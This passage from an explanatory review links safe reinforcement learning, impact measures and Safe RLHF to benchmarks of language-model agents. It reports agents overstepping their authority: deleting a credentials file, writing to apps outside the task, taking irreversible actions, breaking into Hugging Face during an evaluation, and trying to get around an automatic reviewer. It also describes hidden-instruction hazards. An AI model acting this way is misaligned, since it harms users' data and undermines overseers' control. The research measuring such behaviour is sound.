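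Two papers can also be linked by citing the same works, which is called bibliographic coupling. The relative reachability paper and the 2024 survey share at least five references: *Concrete Problems*, García and Fernández, Moldovan and Abbeel, Turchetta and colleagues, and a 2018 paper on safe exploration by Gal Dalal and colleagues. The AUP paper also shares at least five with the survey, including Altman's book. People in both traditions have thus been reading some of the same papers, most of which come from safe RL.

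### How far six works can take the argument

Two of the three later alignment papers cite García and Fernández, which refutes the claim that alignment researchers never cite safe RL. Three papers are too few to show how often they do. Even if the papers had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such papers that cite García and Fernández would run from 9% to 99%. They were not drawn at random, since two of them introduced the best-known impact measures and the third is a recent descendant of AUP.

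There is even less evidence from safe RL, because one of the two surveys came too early to cite work on impact measures. If one safe RL paper in ten cited such work, a researcher would have to check 29 randomly chosen papers for a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. Surveys are also a poor substitute for ordinary papers, because they cite far more works and their authors choose a scope in advance.

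A low count also needs a standard of comparison, since the two literatures differ greatly in size. Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant literature consisted of 2,000 works, 20 of them on impact measures, and that every paper cited 40 of these works at random. The average paper would then cite 0.4 works on impact measures, and about two-thirds of papers would cite none, even though no one was avoiding the topic. Almost all the references in an alignment paper would be to safe RL. By this standard, the lack of citations to impact measures in safe RL papers is unremarkable, and alignment papers cite safe RL less than chance would predict, even though their counts in the table look high. Authors don't choose references at random, but any serious measurement would need a similar correction for size.

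Bibliometric studies can make that correction because they use software to trace links across large collections of papers. Roytburg and Miller published one in December 2025, but it measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. Such a comparison could count both impact measures and constrained RL as safety research, so its results can't be applied to these two literatures.

### Why the links are uneven

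Several people have worked on both sides, so ignorance of the other literature is not a convincing explanation. Dario Amodei is first author of *Concrete Problems* and one of the three researchers who released Safety Gym. David Lindner wrote about the difficulties of impact penalties in 2021 and led a study on inferring safety constraints from demonstrations in 2023. Pieter Abbeel co-authored two of the works cited in the part of *Concrete Problems* on side effects and three of those cited in the part on safe exploration. He also co-authored five of the references in the relative reachability paper, five in the AUP paper and at least seven in García and Fernández's survey.

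The acknowledgements also suggest that the alignment researchers had heard of safe RL. Krakovna and colleagues thank Jaime Fisac, whose reachability framework kept a quadrotor from hitting the ground. Turner and colleagues thank Thomas Dietterich and Alan Fern, and García and Fernández cite a paper the two co-wrote on learning from practice and criticism. These contacts don't prove that ideas passed between the fields.

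Separate venues don't explain much either. Armstrong first published on a forum, and García and Fernández published in a machine learning journal, but later work in both traditions appeared at the same conferences.

| Conference | Safe RL | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Turchetta and colleagues, 2016 | Krakovna and colleagues on future tasks, 2020 |
| ICLR | Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018 | Shah and colleagues, 2019 |
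| IJCAI | Wachi and colleagues, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 2018 |

Vocabulary is a more plausible obstacle, though it would mostly hinder safe RL researchers looking for alignment work. A search for "cost", "constraint" and "budget" will miss much of the work on "impact", "baselines" and "side effects". Readers can miss a connection even when the notation is shared. Turner and colleagues write the weight of their penalty as $\lambda$, the usual symbol for a Lagrange multiplier, but introduce it by analogy with supervised learning. Vocabulary can't have kept alignment researchers away from the safe RL literature, because the relative reachability paper opens with the question of how to design "safe reinforcement learning agents".

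The alignment researchers' own explanation is that they had a different problem. Safe RL protects against harms that somebody has specified, and they were worried about harms that nobody had specified. This explains why both papers cite safe RL and then move on. It doesn't explain why a paper on how to set a penalty's weight omits the dual update, because setting the weight poses the same difficulty whether or not anyone has specified the harm. It also doesn't explain why later authors neglected the impact budget, which *Concrete Problems* had mentioned in 2016.

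Differences in testing probably account for more. A machine learning paper has to cite the methods it compares itself with, and each tradition's tests are poorly suited to the other's methods. A safe RL benchmark reports a cost at every step, and the algorithms learn from it. In the side-effect grids, the harm appears only in a score that the agent never sees. An algorithm such as CPO would receive no cost there, so it would satisfy any budget, behave like ordinary RL and push the box into the corner. On a safe RL benchmark, an impact measure would have to estimate a cost that competing algorithms receive directly. It would probably perform worse than they do, and the result would be weak evidence about whether it prevents unlisted harms.

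Shared software also encourages safe reinforcement learning researchers to cite each other's work. Wachi and colleagues list the open-source packages that contain each algorithm in their table, and 13 of the algorithms, none of them an impact measure, are available in a single package, OmniSafe. Someone with a new constrained method can compare it with many established ones with little extra work, and will then cite them all. Turner and colleagues compared their impact measure, AUP, with relative reachability, an ordinary Q-learning agent and altered versions of AUP.

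Some papers connect the two literatures by treating side effects as a constrained problem. Zhang and colleagues did this with a robot that asks which features it can change, and both Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues cite them. Srivastava and colleagues also used a CMDP, which comes from safe reinforcement learning, but they compared it with an earlier method from the alignment work on side effects. A fairer common test would hide the harm from every agent, let each method build its own cost from the same information, and give those costs to the same constrained algorithm.

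## How do both approaches appear in work on language-model agents?

Researchers applied safe RL to language models in training and examined side effects in testing. A language model is a policy in the sense used so far. Its state is the prompt $x$, and its action is the response $y$ or, for an agent that uses software tools, each command it issues. Developers often adjust this policy with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward.

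### Two scores for every response

If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked responses to the same prompt once for each quality. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

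The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R(x,y)$, and the harm judgements train a cost model $C(x,y)$. The cost model has to fit both the rankings and the safety marks:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ more harmful than } y_2) = \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \Pr(y \text{ harmful}) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under the second equation, a response with a cost of 0 is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and one with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being harmful. Rankings alone could not set this zero point, because adding the same number to every cost leaves the differences between them unchanged.

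Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every response, which is an almost-sure limit. They considered this too hard to guarantee with RL, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d$$

If the whole response counts as one action, this is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) whose runs last one step. The budget limits the average cost, so it controls the share of harmful responses only indirectly. For example, if nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is 0, although the tenth is almost certainly harmful.

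The algorithm is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier that follows a moving average of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the update as

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is the average cost relative to the budget. Working with the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With $\alpha J_C = 0.1$, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 10% in one step, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 1%. A model that has been safe for a long time would thus be slow to react if it started to exceed the budget.

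Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Annotators marked 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by a margin that implies they would prefer it in about 89% of comparisons. Some of the evaluation prompts came from the same exercises in provoking harmful answers as the training prompts, so the low figure is weak evidence of safety against new kinds of attack. The cost model's errors also limit the method, since it correctly classified between 85% and 96% of responses as safe or harmful, depending on the round.

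The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and found that each gave a worse balance than the changing multiplier. In theory, if a fixed weight equals the right multiplier, the best constrained policy is among the policies that are optimal for that weight. The advantage may therefore come from how the multiplier changes during training, or the researchers may have missed a good weight between 2 and 5, the widest gap among the moderate values they tried.

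### Constrained fine-tuning since then

Most later work keeps the reward and the cost but changes how the algorithm balances them. Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computation this takes. That paper builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference comparisons. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had already combined DPO with a constraint.

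A second problem is that simple multiplier updates can be unstable. The two-route robot met its budget only on average across rounds, but a developer releases one model, not an average of the models produced during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) therefore aims for a guarantee about the final policy. Its method updates both the model and the multipliers with added "optimistic" steps, which use recent changes to anticipate the next one.

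*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of the moving multiplier. A fixed penalty can enforce a budget if it applies only to the excess. For the two-route robot, which goes fast with probability $p$ and has a budget of 0.5, the objective would be

$$8 + 2p - w \max(0,\ p - 0.5).$$

For any $w$ above 2, this rises until $p = 0.5$ and falls afterwards, so the coin toss is the only best choice. No ordinary penalty in the reward could achieve this, because the excess depends on the average over all runs, and a reward for a single state and action can't depend on that average.

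*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that make the constraint stricter: HC-RLHF (2025), which replaces the limit on the average with one that holds at high confidence, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. A limit on the distribution can catch the tenth response in the example above. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

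These changes improve efficiency, stability and the strength of the guarantee, but the constraint still applies to the content of a response. Dai and colleagues studied only single exchanges and left longer conversations to future work. An agent with access to a computer may do more harm through its actions than through its text. For example, "I've tidied the folder" is a harmless sentence even if the agent has deleted the only copy of a password file.

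### What counts as an unwanted change?

Like the grids in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, benchmarks for language-model agents now test for damaging side effects as well as task performance. Researchers give the agent an ordinary request and check whether it did the job and whether it did anything else.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define the unwanted change by what the user authorised. If $A$ is the set of authorised actions, an operation is overeager when

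$$op \notin A \quad \text{and} \quad \big(\text{it writes something, or it reads from a list of sensitive places}\big).$$

In the main example, a user asks for a folder to be tidied that holds two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the credentials for a live database. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Most of the agents in the example also deleted the settings file.

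In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) allow an agent to read anything but to write only to apps that its task needs. They also flag irreversible effects outside the task. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) specify one harmful outcome for each task and test for it when the agent has finished.

| | Qu and colleagues | Lia and Dipta | Chen and colleagues |
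|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted change | Unauthorised write or sensitive read | Write to an app outside the task, or an irreversible effect beyond it | One named harm per task |
| Evidence | Log of actions, files before and after | Log of calls, final databases | Final state |
| Detects a change that the agent later reverses? | If one of the tests covers it | Yes, for writes to other apps | No |
| Detects a harm that nobody anticipated? | No | If it involves another app | No |

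Qu and colleagues define the problem by authorisation, but their software detects it with a list of "traps", such as the deletion of the settings file. They acknowledge that this works only where researchers can list the boundaries beforehand. The test of app boundaries comes closest to the aim of impact measures, because it covers every write to the wrong app without requiring researchers to specify what would be bad about it. It is also crude, because it misses harm inside the apps that the task needs.

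### How often agents overstep

Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios and collected about 7,500 runs. They included a scenario only if an agent could finish the task without setting off a trap and a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action for three models, each tested in four agent products.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
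|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. Asking did not noticeably reduce task completion. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out. This supports Zhang and colleagues' idea of a robot that asks before changing anything it is unsure about.

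Agents also behaved better when the prompt stated what they were allowed to touch. On 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing that statement raised GLM-4.6's rate from 0% to 17.1% and the other two models' rates by 12 and 17 percentage points. This is the paper's most striking result, but the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points in the full benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied. The absolute rates may be somewhat too high, because about a quarter of the software's alarms were false when a person checked 50 runs. All the false alarms came from one of the most common categories of trap.

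Lia and Dipta asked what happens when the surroundings stop cooperating. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps, and planted up to four hazards in each:

- a message from someone other than the user that asks for a change to the task
- text hidden in a record that tells the agent to do something unrelated
- a request that requires writing to an app outside the task
- an error that doesn't reveal whether the agent's last action went through.

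Every task also has a clean version with the same instruction and the same correct result. Across 16 models, the pass rate fell from 69.5% in the clean versions to 31.3% with all the hazards present.

Most of that fall comes from agents obeying the wrong person, which is a different problem from side effects. The results for the third hazard are more relevant. In clean versions, agents wrote to an app outside the task in 0.5% of runs and caused an irreversible effect beyond the task in 1.5%. When something in the agent's surroundings contained a request for such a write, these figures rose to 24.5% and 25.2%. Agents also mishandled the ambiguous error in about half of their runs, often by repeating an action without checking, and in about a fifth of all runs the action took effect twice. A designer listing harms to avoid could forget to include duplicate payments, for example.

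Better models were not safer here. The five with the highest pass rates on clean tasks lost 46.7 points when all the hazards were present, while the five with the lowest lost 24.5. This is partly because stronger agents read more of their surroundings, so they encounter more of the hazards. The weaker models seem to benefit from doing less, as Burden and colleagues' least-trained agent did in SafeLife.

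Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for failures. They started with 200 shell-scripting tasks. For each task, a language model made a small, innocent change to the instruction and wrote a test for a possible harm. If an agent passed the original task's test and also caused the harm, the changed instruction and its harm test became a candidate. If not, the language model revised its proposal, up to five attempts in all. From 1,046 candidates, they kept the 150 with the highest average ratings from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which had also written the proposals.

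One task asks the agent to append one file to another and renumber the lines. The added sentence requires that rerunning the script not append the same material twice. The agent satisfies this by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to touch. The table shows the results for four models that were not used to build the benchmark.

| Model | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
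|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Three human annotators checked 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 84% of them valid. In the rest, the request was unrealistic, the outcome was arguably part of what was requested, or the test was faulty. Even if the same share of all 150 tasks were invalid and the agents "failed" every invalid one, the harm would occur in about half of the valid tasks, so the main finding would still hold.

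A task entered the benchmark only if some agent had already done damage on it, so the 58.2% does not measure the rate of harm in everyday work. The 1.5% in Lia and Dipta's clean tasks is closer to a rate of unprovoked harm, though it counts only irreversible effects in a simulated world. AuthorizationBench, which built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority, gives an estimate between the two. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) reports that agents there acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. The spread shows how much the choice of tasks matters, and a company cannot use any of these figures to predict how often its own agents will delete the wrong file.

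### What developers measure

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's cards cover destructive actions in the alignment assessment, while "agentic safety" mainly covers malicious users and planted instructions. Anthropic reported that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.8 did the most damage of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested. The two results are compatible, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still do badly on tasks chosen to expose its failures. Anthropic acknowledged in its later card for Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

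In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be above zero, and how far above depends on the number of cases tested. Even after 100 cases with no violations, it could be as high as 3%.

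In the system card, OpenAI also describes tests in simulated browsers and workplaces that cover unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and the bypassing of controls. It found Astra "significantly less likely" than Sol to cause these problems. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, adds results from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra triggered about half as many serious alarms as Sol and never tried to get around an automatic reviewer, while Sol tried to in 5% of cases.

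Lia and Dipta's results partly support OpenAI, because Astra had the highest pass rate of the 16 models when all four hazards were present, at 72.5%. But a request to write to an app outside the task was enough on its own to lower its pass rate from 90.8% on clean tasks to 65.2%. Astra may therefore keep to an explicit target in a security test but still cross boundaries that it has to infer. A commentary on LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that counts of alarms on mundane tasks cannot support general claims about a model's alignment. That seems right for alignment as a whole, but such counts are still useful evidence about the specific behavior they measure, such as deleting files.

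### Which formal ideas carried over

Cost functions, budgets and multipliers carried over almost unchanged, though mainly into fine-tuning. The benchmarks could use them as well. If $g$ is 1 when the agent completes the task and $h$ is 1 when the harm test detects damage, a developer could train an agent to solve

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[g] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[h] \le d.$$

Since $h$ is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability of harm, so a budget of 0.05 would allow harm on at most 5% of runs. This avoids a problem in Safe RLHF, where very safe responses can offset a harmful one. The three benchmark papers test agents but don't train them this way. Training on the benchmarks' harms would add them to the list of known harms, so a good score would no longer show how the agent treats unlisted ones.

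Reversibility has carried over to language-model agents as a rule of thumb. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that these labels are only advisory. It also describes POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, much as a shield blocks unsafe ones. Neither approach measures how many options an action closes off, as relative reachability would, and the "destructive" label is the same whether a tool deletes one file or a thousand.

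Pochampally tested whether models take reversibility into account, using pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, for example, the action is either moving a thumbnail to the trash or deleting it permanently. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs on reversibility and stakes also differed in some other way. All ten models stopped to ask less often when they had to carry out the task than when they judged somebody else's proposal. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

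Baselines appear only in a simple form. Qu and colleagues compare the files before and after each run, so their baseline is the starting state. In a sealed test environment, where nobody else changes anything, this gives the same result as a baseline of inaction. On a shared computer, a colleague's edits would count as the agent's side effects, as the melted ice counted as the robot's, unless a log showed who made each change. Lia and Dipta confirmed that an agent that does nothing fails every task, but they used this to check the tasks, not to measure impact.

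Software allows a better baseline because a developer can copy a virtual machine, leave the copy alone and compare the two afterwards. That would make inaction baselines practical for files and databases, though not for e-mails to people outside the machine. None of the three benchmarks uses this method or has a general measure of deviation. Each test returns yes or no, and nothing in the benchmarks corresponds to AUP's auxiliary goals.

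The main exception is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, whose version of AUP also works for systems without Q-values.

### Whom these papers cite

Constrained fine-tuning remains linked to safe RL. Dai and colleagues and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* both cite Altman's book, and *BeaverTails* (2023), the dataset paper behind Safe RLHF, names PPO-Lagrangian as its algorithm. In the safe RL literature, Wachi and colleagues describe fine-tuning language models as a crucial new use of safe RL and give Safe RLHF as a representative example.

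The benchmark papers have much weaker links to either tradition. Chen and colleagues call their subject side effects but cite no work on impact measures or safe RL. Qu and colleagues also cite no work from either tradition, though they cite Krakovna's work on specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. Lia and Dipta's review of related work covers other agent benchmarks, prompt injection and questions of authority. All three papers cite ToolEmu, a 2023 test in which a language model imitates the tools so that risky actions have no real consequences, and they appear to have developed from this line of work on agent safety.

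Some papers on language models cite the older work. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) cites *Leave no Trace* along with the first AUP paper and an early paper on empowerment. It also cites work on planning with language models. Planning needs a model of what actions do, and so does any impact measure that compares the agent's future with one in which it did nothing.
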